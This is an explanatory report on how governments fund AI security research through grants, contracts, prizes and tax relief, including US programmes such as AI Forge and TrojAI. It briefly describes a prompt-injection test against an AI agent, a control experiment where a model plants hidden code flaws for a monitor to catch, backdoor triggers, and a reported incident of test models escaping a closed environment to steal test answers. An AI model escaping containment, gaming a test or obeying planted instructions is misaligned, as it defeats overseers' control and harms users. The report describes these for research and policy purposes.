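# Government incentives for AI security research: grants, prizes, tax relief and their effects

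## What is AI security research, and how can a government pay for it?

AI security research is research on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack, theft and misuse, and on keeping them under human control. The companies that build AI do some of it at their own expense. Governments pay for more, mostly through grants and research contracts, but they can also offer prizes, promise to buy a finished product, cut a company's taxes or provide time on public computers. These instruments are older than modern AI, and economists have studied several closely in medicine, energy and defence. There is much less direct evidence about AI. In all these fields, the main puzzle is how much of the research that a government pays for would have happened anyway.

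### Three meanings of "AI security"

The phrase has three common uses, and an announcement of new money for "AI security" can refer to any of them.

One kind of AI security research aims to protect AI systems themselves. An attacker may try to steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which amount to the product), corrupt its training data, or write inputs that make it misbehave. An AI agent, for example, is a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser and an email account. To test one, researchers can hide an instruction in a web page to forward the user's emails to a stranger. They count how often the agent obeys, then test whether a filter or a change in training reduces the count. This research also covers misuse, since a person who coaxes a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon has defeated its safeguards.

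AI security research can also address risks from the AI system itself, without an outside attacker. A capable system might pursue something other than what its designers and users intend (the problem of alignment), or it might evade their efforts to correct it. In a typical project on control, researchers give a strong model a series of programming jobs and tell it to slip a hidden flaw into some of them. A weaker model that the researchers trust more then reviews the code, and they measure how many flaws it misses for a given amount of human checking. The result is evidence about whether a company could safely use a model whose motives it cannot verify.

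Finally, "AI security" can mean using AI to defend other computers. A project might build a system that reads the source code of widely used software, finds flaws an attacker could exploit, and writes the repairs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a prize contest on this task, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. The AI in such a project may itself be easy to attack. Below, "AI security research" covers the first two meanings in full, and the third only where a public programme pays for the research.

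Britain is the main reason for classing alignment and control as "security" research. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". The listed concerns are broader than the move towards defending against cyberattacks described in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Ten days later Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. It covers future security risks as well as present ones, and cites a warning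 in that year's International AI Safety Report about AI without "the checks and balances of people directing them". The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still invites work on "AI safety and security" together. The name therefore changed much more than the research did, although the institute did narrow its public remit.

American officials also mix the meanings. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual account of federal computing research, has one short entry on the security and resilience of AI systems. The entry covers work on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, countering "AI-driven cyber threats", and protecting models from manipulation and data leaks. Readers cannot tell from it how much money went to each kind of research.

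### The instruments

The instruments differ mainly in who decides what to study and who loses money if the study fails.

| Instrument | What the government does | Who chooses the topic | Who bears the risk of failure | When the money arrives | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives money for a proposed piece of research, usually after a competition, and does not ask for it back | The researcher, within a field the funder names | The government | Before or during the work | Universities and non-profits, sometimes companies |
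| Research contract | Buys a specified piece of research | The government | The government if it reimburses costs; the contractor if the price is fixed | During the work or on delivery | Companies, universities, laboratories |
| Prize | Pays whoever reaches a stated goal | The government sets the goal; entrants choose the method | The entrants | After success | Anyone eligible who can finance the work first |
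| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy a product that meets a specification | The government, through the specification | The developer | On delivery | Companies able to finish and supply a product |
| Tax credit | Subtracts a sum from the tax a company owes | The company, within the legal definition of research | Mostly the company; the government loses the credit | After the spending, through the tax return | Companies that owe tax; others only if the credit is refundable, meaning payable in cash |
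| Tax deduction | Subtracts a sum from a company's taxable income | The company, within the legal definition | Mostly the company; the government loses the forgone tax | After the spending, through the tax return | Companies with taxable profits |
| Free computing time | Lends time on public or donated machines | The researcher, subject to the funder's approval | The government for the machine time; the researcher for everything else | During the work, in kind | Mostly academic researchers, some small companies |

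The table is simplified, and "the government chooses" often means that several bodies choose in turn. For example, the White House (2025), in its memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2027, told agencies to favour AI and quantum science, and the agencies then write their own calls for proposals. The timing of grant payments also varies. AISI normally pays the winners of one of its funds monthly in arrears, against milestones, so they need some cash of their own to start.

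A tax credit is worth much more than a deduction of the same size. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a $100,000 deduction saves a profitable company $21,000, while a $100,000 credit saves it the full $100,000.

US companies receive far more federal research money through contracts than through grants. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government's statistical office for science, estimates in its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* that the federal government funded $32.0 billion of research and development inside companies in 2023. Contracts accounted for $30.8 billion of that, and grants and all other agreements for $1.2 billion. These figures cover every field, and most of the money went to defence, so the split for AI security could be different. Still, a company that wants federal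 research money will usually have to do the research an agency has specified.

### One team and $500,000

Suppose a university team wants $500,000 to study attacks on AI agents. The money would cover two researchers' salaries for about two years and some rented computing time.

The government could use push funding, which pays for research in advance or as it goes along, whatever the outcome. The obvious form is a grant, but a contract would also work if an agency wanted specific agents tested against specific attacks by a set date. Free computing time would cover the team's computing but not its salaries. Tax relief is also push funding, because a company gets it for spending money on research, whether or not the research succeeds. It wouldn't directly help this team, though, because a university generally owes no tax on its research.

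Pull funding pays only for a result. The government might announce a prize for the first defence that blocks 99% of the attacks in a secret test. How large would the prize have to be? If the team needs to spend a cost *C* and has a probability *p* of winning, a prize *P* covers its costs on average only when

*p* × *P* ≥ *C*.

If *C* is $500,000 and the team has a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize must be at least $2 million. The team still has to raise the $500,000 up front, with a three-in-four chance of losing it. A large company can take that risk, but most university groups can't without outside backing. The government benefits because it pays nothing if nobody succeeds and doesn't have to guess in advance which team has the best idea.

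Suppose the government chooses the grant. The grant's additionality is the research that would not have happened without it. If the team had no other source of money, the whole $500,000 study is additional. But if a charitable foundation was ready to pay $300,000 for a smaller version and withdraws when it hears about the grant, the $500,000 of public money buys only $200,000 of extra research, or 40 cents' worth per dollar. The other $300,000 replaces private money, which economists call crowding out.

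How much AI security gains depends on what the foundation does with its $300,000. The field gains the full $500,000 if the foundation gives that money to another AI security team, but only $200,000 if the money goes to malaria research, though few people would consider the other $300,000 wasted.

Crowding out can also happen through hiring, because few researchers know how to attack an AI agent. If the team hires two of them away from a group that was securing hospital software, society loses some of that group's work, and the loss is harder to see in a budget. The opposite can also happen if an early finding persuades an AI company to pay for a follow-up that it would never have started itself.

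Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a team would have done without the grant. Funders sometimes ask applicants directly. AISI, for example, asks for Challenge Fund proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants are unlikely to say that their work would go ahead anyway. Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost is far more informative.

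*Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that public research money complements private money rather than crowding it out, because public money pays for early ideas and private money turns them into products. Its historical evidence includes federal support for the first chatbot in the 1960s and for neural networks later on. Current figures fit this division. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reported that 79% of business R&D in 2023 was development of products and processes, and only 6% was basic research. But the history shows that companies built on public research, not that they would have done less without it. It also concerns AI in general over several decades. A grant for work that an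 AI company was about to do next year could still crowd out that company's spending.

The last term is spillover, a benefit or harm from research that falls on people who didn't pay for it. If the team publishes a new defence, every company that sells agents can copy it, and their customers are safer without having paid for the study. CSIS counts interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs), cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects that promise little short-term return to any single company. The case for a subsidy usually starts from this lack of return. A paper that explains a new attack in detail has a harmful spillover, because it helps attackers at least until the developers fix the flaw.

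### How much money there is

US federal agencies outside defence put roughly $3.3 billion into AI R&D in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS, about a fifth of the $16 billion that a national commission had urged for that year. The National Science and Technology Council's tables, excluding the Department of War (formerly Defense), give the same figure for 2025 and $2.2 billion for fiscal 2026, though the 2026 figure is the president's request and not final spending. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), or some 87 times the federal sum. That comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because investors' money also pays for data centres and sales staff. The closest like-for-like figure comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' survey, in which companies reported spending $62.4 billion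 of their own money on AI R&D in the United States in 2023, plus $2.4 billion from others. The center's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives a total of $20.6 billion for 2020. Both years' figures rely heavily on estimates for companies that did not answer. On this measure, business outspends the non-defence agencies by about twenty to one. European governments spend less than the American government. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in their AI contracts over 2013–2024, $1.6 billion of it British, compared with $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants.

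Only part of each of these sums goes to security, and the public accounts do not show how much. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for well over a third of the $3.3 billion. Government Executive (2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 budget request broadly spared AI from major cuts and set aside $1.2 billion for AI across the Department of Energy, with a focus on improving energy systems. Most of that money is for using AI. The National Science and Technology Council lists the security and resilience of AI systems as one of six focus areas within federal AI research, but its budget tables divide the money by agency and broad field and do not list security separately.

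## Why might companies do too little of this research on their own?

The usual argument for public money is based on a market failure, meaning that companies can act sensibly in their own interest and still leave worthwhile research undone. The argument has four premises.

1. Security research benefits people who do not pay for it.
2. Companies weigh only their own return when they decide what to fund.
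3. They therefore stop too early, and turn down projects worth more to society than they cost.
4. A subsidy can close the gap at an acceptable cost.

The third premise does not follow from the first two, because companies would fund every worthwhile project if each one also paid for itself, however much outsiders gained. Someone who accepts the first three premises can still oppose a subsidy, because the government might choose projects badly or another policy might achieve the same result for less money.

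### Where the argument comes from

Economists explained most of the reasons companies underinvest in research long before modern AI. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that basic research often proves useful in a field far from the one where it began, so the company that financed it may have no product that can use the result. Nelson expected companies with many product lines to do more basic research, since a surprising result is more likely to suit one of them. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), treated an invention as information, which is expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Arrow added that research is risky and that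 companies cannot fully insure against failure. He therefore expected a free market to spend too little on research, especially basic research.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought economics to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). One example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson also explained why software companies sell insecure products. The first company to attract many users tends to keep them, so companies benefit from releasing products quickly, and buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software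 will not pay extra for security.

Nelson and Arrow wrote about useful knowledge that other people can copy, while Anderson's concern was damage that falls on others. AI security involves both problems, and a policy that corrects one may have no effect on the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a company could spend $1 million to develop a defence for AI agents. It expects a return of $0.8 million, and other people would gain $0.7 million. The company declines because it would lose $0.2 million, even though society as a whole would gain $0.5 million.

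A subsidy changes the decision if it covers the company's loss. If the project costs *C*, the company's own return is *B*, and the government pays a share *s* of the cost, the company goes ahead when

*B* > (1 − *s*) × *C*.

Here *s* must be more than 20%. The same subsidy has quite different effects on other $1 million projects, though.

| Project | Return to the company | Return to others | Net gain to society | Without a subsidy | With a subsidy just above 20% |
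|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | Company declines | Goes ahead, and society gains |
| Profitable fix | $1.1 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | Company goes ahead | Goes ahead as before; the subsidy adds nothing |
| Weak idea | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | −$0.1 million | Company declines | Goes ahead, and society loses |

The profitable fix benefits outsiders as much as the shared defence does, but it needs no public money. The weak idea also benefits outsiders, but not enough to justify its cost. A spillover alone therefore doesn't justify a subsidy. The government has to find worthwhile projects that companies won't do on their own, and it can't see the numbers in the table. Companies have a better idea of them, but they also have an incentive to describe a profitable fix as unprofitable to get a subsidy.

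How much waste is acceptable depends heavily on the size of the spillover. Suppose that raising a dollar of tax costs the economy another 25 cents, because taxes discourage some work and investment. A $200,000 subsidy then costs the economy an extra $50,000. Subsidising the shared defence still leaves society $450,000 better off, while subsidising the profitable fix leaves it $50,000 worse off. The government could therefore pay for nine profitable fixes for every shared defence and break even. But if the shared defence were worth only $250,000 to others, the subsidy would gain nothing, even if it paid only for projects that would not otherwise have happened.

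### What companies fix and what they leave

Companies do fix failures that lose them customers. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants more public research on AI reliability, cites polling that puts Americans' trust in AI at just 32%. A company whose AI agents reliably resisted hidden instructions would have something valuable to sell. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that companies that manage AI risk well could even overtake rivals that reached advanced AI first, because they would lose less of the benefit to accidents.

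This incentive works only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Many buyers probably can't tell the difference, like the software customers Anderson describes.

The benefits of prevention also reach competitors. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, warned Congress in 2023 that one major AI accident could erase America's lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. A company that prevents such an accident protects its rivals' sales as well as its own, and the rivals pay nothing. However, a few large companies dominate advanced AI, and a company with a large share of the market gets a large share of the benefits of a safer industry. By Nelson's reasoning, companies that use one model in dozens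 of products should also be unusually willing to study how it works.

The premise that companies weigh only their own return isn't literally true. AI companies publish some safety research that their rivals can copy, and many of their researchers care about the risks for reasons other than profit. In the worked example, a company would fund the shared defence on its own if it valued each dollar of benefit to others at about 29 cents, since 0.29 × the $0.7 million benefit to others covers the $0.2 million shortfall. That isn't an unreasonably high standard for a company with a declared interest in safety.

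Competition can discourage companies from putting enough work into security research. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that if it keeps racing, "maybe I'm safer than the other people". *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the situation as a game in which incentives favour faster development until the players have some way to coordinate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. A subsidy can lower the cost of security research for a racing company, but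 it does not remove the reward for finishing first.

*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls for federal funding for high-risk research on robustness, reliability and interpretability. More generally, it seeks funding for work that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish. A company may develop a defence and keep it secret, in which case only its own customers benefit. A grant that required publication could therefore be useful even if the company would have done the research anyway.

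The gap that advocates mention most is basic understanding of AI models. Studying how their models reach their outputs could help companies find faults, but much of what they learned would apply to rivals' models as well. This is close to Nelson's original argument. Advocates sometimes weaken it by adding that the research is very difficult. A project that will probably fail is a worse investment for society too, so difficulty is not a market failure unless companies are more averse to risk than society should be.

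Defence against foreign governments is a matter of knowledge as well as money.

If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the company loses some sales, but the country may lose a military advantage, a loss the company does not bear. A later CNAS report (2025) finds that the private sector lacks national security expertise, and CNAS's submission to the White House notes that federal researchers have access to classified information. The case for a public role is strong here, though part of that role is sharing intelligence rather than paying for research.

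Failures among many interacting agents are harder to attribute to anyone. A company can test its own agents, but it has less reason to study how they interact with agents from five other companies inside a customer's network. Jackson applies to this problem Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems with tightly linked parts and little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and conventional safety devices cannot prevent all of them.

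In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the incident as a sign that competing companies will not develop the science of reliable AI fast enough, and calls on Congress to fund that science.

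One incident cannot show how much worthwhile research companies turn down, and advocates can cite it to support almost any budget. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response*, the president of the University of Arizona asks for at least $3 billion a year for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to connect supercomputers, laboratories and datasets. Most of that money would not go to security research. Similarly, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) calls research on AI reliability and security "urgently needed", but this does not show that companies neglect it.

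### How lopsided is the spending?

AI companies very likely spend much more on making their systems capable than on making them safe. Advocates often claim that they spend tens or hundreds of times more, but the ratio is uncertain because it comes from outsiders' estimates that measure different things.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, uses headcounts to suggest that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and says investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. Olson calls the headcount a rough estimate. Headcounts also leave out computing time, a major cost of AI research, so they could mislead in either direction.

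*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. CNAS puts private AI investment in the United States that year at $109.1 billion, about a thousand times as much. A better comparison is the $62.4 billion that companies reported spending on their own AI research and development in 2023, which is about 600 times the safety estimate, although this figure is also American rather than global and comes from a different year. The $100 million may also be too low, because it would support only 200 people worldwide at $500,000 each for salary and computing.

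Estimates of how much safety work companies do could change more with the definition of safety work than with better accounting. If a company has 3,000 technical staff and 60 of them study alignment and control, the ratio of other technical staff to safety staff is 49 to one. Counting another 240 who protect the company's networks, filter dangerous requests and investigate misuse lowers the ratio to nine to one. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully is even harder to classify, because it makes the product both safer and more useful.

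Even an exact ratio would not establish that companies do too little of this research. An airline spends far more on fuel than on studying crashes, but nobody can tell from those two numbers whether it should study crashes more. The answer depends on the value of the next project, the one the company just turned down. A list of promising security projects that AI companies considered and rejected would be much better evidence than any of these ratios.

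### Should the companies pay instead?

AI companies can afford a $1 million project. Why should taxpayers buy it for them?

A rich company would decline to fund the shared defence for the same reason as a poor one, because it would spend $1 million to get $0.8 million back. Wealth does weaken Arrow's point about risk, since a company with hundreds of projects can absorb some failures. It also strengthens the fairness objection, because if the government paid the full $1 million, a rich company would receive $0.8 million of benefit for nothing.

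Legal liability could make some subsidies unnecessary. If the $0.7 million benefit to others is damage that the research would prevent, and courts made the company pay for such damage, the research would be worth $1.5 million to the company and would go ahead without public money. American banks faced this kind of incentive in Anderson's example. Liability would not lead the company to do the research if the $0.7 million is instead what rivals gain by copying the defence, because the company would still receive none of that gain.

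Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company with $50 billion of assets has no more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one. Victims must also show whose system caused the damage, and Jackson notes that uncertainty about the cause often hindered action in RAND's simulated AI crises.

Regulation can act before any damage occurs. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. A company that must pass a security test to sell its product has a reason to fund research on passing it. But regulators can only require safeguards that are already known, and someone has to develop the tests. CNAS recommends that federal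 research money fund standards and benchmarks, among other things, so regulation may increase the need for public research in some areas while reducing it in others.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found that 24 American specialists had limited optimism about most of the 11 legal and policy measures they assessed. The specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers over several rounds and can revise its views. The panel was small and was judging events that have not happened, but its views count against the assumption that regulation or liability would make subsidies unnecessary.

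A government could also require companies to do the research themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator can move computing power into safety research from either of the other uses. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the computing power comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also postpones the benefits to customers.

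In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are both assumptions. The more robust lesson is that making a company fund safety research can leave its customers with less service, just as a public grant leaves taxpayers with less money.

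As a compromise, Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The industry would bear much of the cost, while the government would choose the projects. This answers the fairness objection without relying on each company's own incentives. Others have proposed the opposite approach, tax credits. Jones offers the tax as an idea, not a worked-out policy.

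Jackson quotes a list of policies that Lewis Branscomb drew up in 2006 for protecting infrastructure from terrorism, which includes safety regulation, research subsidies, tax benefits, accountability in court and support for insurance. Branscomb thought governments would need some combination of them. For AI, liability and regulation seem the better first choice where a company's product harms third parties. The case for a subsidy is stronger where the research mainly produces knowledge that everyone can use.

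### How much would a programme have to achieve?

Even if companies do too little of this research, a programme to fill the gap could cost more than it is worth. When nobody can predict the benefits, analysts can use break-even analysis. They work out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the cost, then ask whether that is believable. RAND described an October 2025 report on AI risks in these terms, as a study of "what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

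A RAND study from March 2026 applies the method to research funding. It examines whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks. The calculation below illustrates the method with invented numbers, not RAND's.

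Suppose a national programme costs $10 billion and aims to prevent an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the programme reduces the probability of the disaster by Δ*p*, it breaks even when

Δ*p* × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so Δ*p* must be 0.01, or one percentage point. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would be enough. For a $100 billion disaster, the programme would need to cut the risk by ten percentage points, which is a much taller order. It could also break even without preventing any great disaster, by preventing ten incidents that would have cost $1 billion each. Jackson, summarising earlier work with David Frelinger, describes plausible AI incidents with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more.

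The calculation is simple, but neither the losses from an AI disaster nor how far $10 billion of research would reduce its probability is well known. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the losses. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would help estimate the losses but not the reduction in probability, which is harder to estimate.

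The method also becomes too permissive when the possible loss is enormous. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, a $10 billion programme would pass by reducing its probability by just 0.01 percentage points. Supporters of almost any programme, even a bad one, could claim that much.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows that large sums can be justified. US policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If spending removed the whole risk, this would justify about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, about a tenth of that amount would be justified. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even with no value placed on future generations. The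 forum post on underfunding puts 1% of American GDP at roughly $290 billion, nearly 90 times what federal agencies outside defence spent on all AI research and development in fiscal 2025.

Jones's result covers any effective spending to reduce the risk, and research grants are only one candidate. A reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million value of a life in Jones's calculation. A programme can therefore pass the break-even test by a wide margin and still be a poor use of money compared with the alternatives. Research grants also compete with other priorities within AI policy, where Jackson would put more weight on how society deploys AI and recovers from accidents than on how companies develop models.

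Break-even calculations also tend to assume that public money funds research that would not otherwise happen. If $6 billion of the $10 billion only replaced other funding, the remaining $4 billion would have to produce the entire one-point reduction in risk.

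## What does the United States fund?

Several federal agencies fund AI security research from separate budgets, on a far smaller scale than a $10 billion national effort. DARPA runs time-limited projects with set goals, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly funds research that university scientists propose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models itself and writes voluntary guidelines for companies.

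### AI Forge

The programme closest to AI security research is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026 in collaboration with CAISI. It follows from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, meaning an AI system's ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

The organisers began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems that most needed work. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university applicants, lists 15 of these "challenges", five in each area.

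| Area | What the research should achieve | The five challenges in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Operators can see why a system acts as it does and predict when it will fail | Find the internal causes of a decision; trace failures that emerge only after many steps, without seeing inside the model; automate explanations and check that they are true; follow an agent's plans, tool use and memory; judge AI-generated science that human experts struggle to check |
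| AI control | A system does what its operators intend, and they can correct it quickly when it strays | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help; record where every component came from; confine agents to a secure environment; intervene while an agent is running; design tests that predict real performance |
| Adversarial robustness | A system keeps working while a determined opponent attacks it | Tolerate corrupted training data; adapt defences as attackers learn; protect a group of agents when an attacker controls some of them; secure systems that keep learning after release; agree on credible measures of robustness |

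DARPA justifies the programme as a response to market failure, arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is more convincing for some projects than for others. Any company that sells AI agents has good reason to learn how to confine them, especially since OpenAI's test models broke out of a closed environment in July 2026. Commercial demand is much weaker for an agent that can work with documents at several levels of secrecy without leaking information from one level to another. Both projects fall under the same challenge, so the additionality of AI Forge will depend on which proposals it picks and can't be judged from the list of challenges alone.

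DARPA also hopes to reduce the risk of this research enough that companies will put their own money into it. The programme manager, Matthew Marge, says in the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), that companies have the large models and computing power, universities do the deep basic research, and neither can easily do work that needs both on its own. This is a reasonable case for a partnership. But the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, also invites companies to use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". If a company would have paid the same professors to do the same work, the programme saves that company money and adds little research.

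Military funding also comes with assumptions. The guide says the benefits of letting a system learn continuously in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such learning secure. A team that suspects the risks are too great could still test that idea, but it would be arguing against the premise of its funding.

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. Frequent revision is one answer to the Federation of American Scientists' earlier warning that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal research on AI security permanently behind. The second list has nine challenges instead of 15. It appears in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The list adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers the evidence that would justify trusting a system for a particular job, and a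 challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves.

### From application to demonstration

If the university team with the $500,000 study of attacks on AI agents applied to AI Forge, it would follow the steps described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

1. The university joins the AI Forge forum. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, sends members a call for proposals.
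2. The team writes a five-page abstract addressing one challenge. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, so the team may first have to beat its own colleagues.
3. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day. They generally pay their own way there.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
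5. The team has 12 months to do the work, and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Legally, this is closer to a research contract than a grant. The government names the problem and the university proposes a method. The team would also have to change its plan, because its two researchers expected to work for about two years. It could cut the study down, or hire more people and finish in one year if it could find them quickly enough.

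The lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Foreign nationals can fill other roles if they get approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part, even as partners.

Winners should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse the work, including commercially. The public may therefore benefit even from a project that a company would have done anyway.

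DARPA has published the size of the awards but no total budget. In its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first call capped each project at $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. If overhead adds 50% to direct costs, only $1 million of that pays for research. Cloud computing and AI model credits come on top of the cap.

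Five awards at the cap would cost $7.5 million a year plus computing, or about 0.2% of what the non-defence agencies spent on AI research and development in fiscal 2025. Five is a guess at what "several" means, but even 20 awards would come to less than 1%. Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information, and if all of them competed for five awards, about 4% would win.

Free computing may be worth more to some teams than the cash, because few universities can afford to run large experiments on the most capable models. Credits for querying a company's model let researchers test its behaviour, but most work on a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights. A team doing that work would need special permission from a company or would have to use a model whose weights are public.

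GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first call had closed by August 2026, when the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. It is therefore much too early to judge whether AI Forge works. The organisers planned to publish the next schedule on 23 October.

### TrojAI and SABER

The older security programmes better show how an agency can test what it has paid for. IARPA started TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in AI models. An attacker can create a backdoor by corrupting a model's training so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a chosen trigger. For example, a model that reads road signs could identify every stop sign correctly except those with a particular sticker.

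NIST ran the tests. It prepared large sets of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams practised on models they were told were clean or backdoored, then submitted detection software that NIST ran on models they had never seen. The software estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

One of the scores, the cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes. If the software assigns a probability *q* to the correct answer, the penalty is

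−ln(*q*).

A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 0.69 per model. If it gives a 99% chance of being clean to a model that has a backdoor, the penalty for that model is 4.6. A team therefore can't do well by making confident guesses, and the sponsor can compare very different methods on a single scale.

This design is strong because the testers know the right answer, which is rare in security. Its weakness is that NIST planted the backdoors, so a method could detect those made NIST's way and still miss one from a foreign intelligence service with more time and different techniques.

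DARPA's GARD programme worked on defences against deceptive inputs. Its later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to test military AI such as the software in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The testing has to happen in the field because an attack that fools a model in a computer simulation may fail outdoors, where the light changes and the vehicle is moving. The results should be useful to the armed forces, but they will probably have less spillover than open university research because the military has good reason not to publish ways to defeat its own equipment.

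### The National Science Foundation

NSF, by contrast, usually announces a broad subject and lets researchers propose their own questions. Outside scientists review the proposals, and NSF staff choose among them. A typical grant lasts for several years, and its holder writes progress reports but doesn't have to pass a test at the end. This suits research with an uncertain goal, but it also makes failure harder to see.

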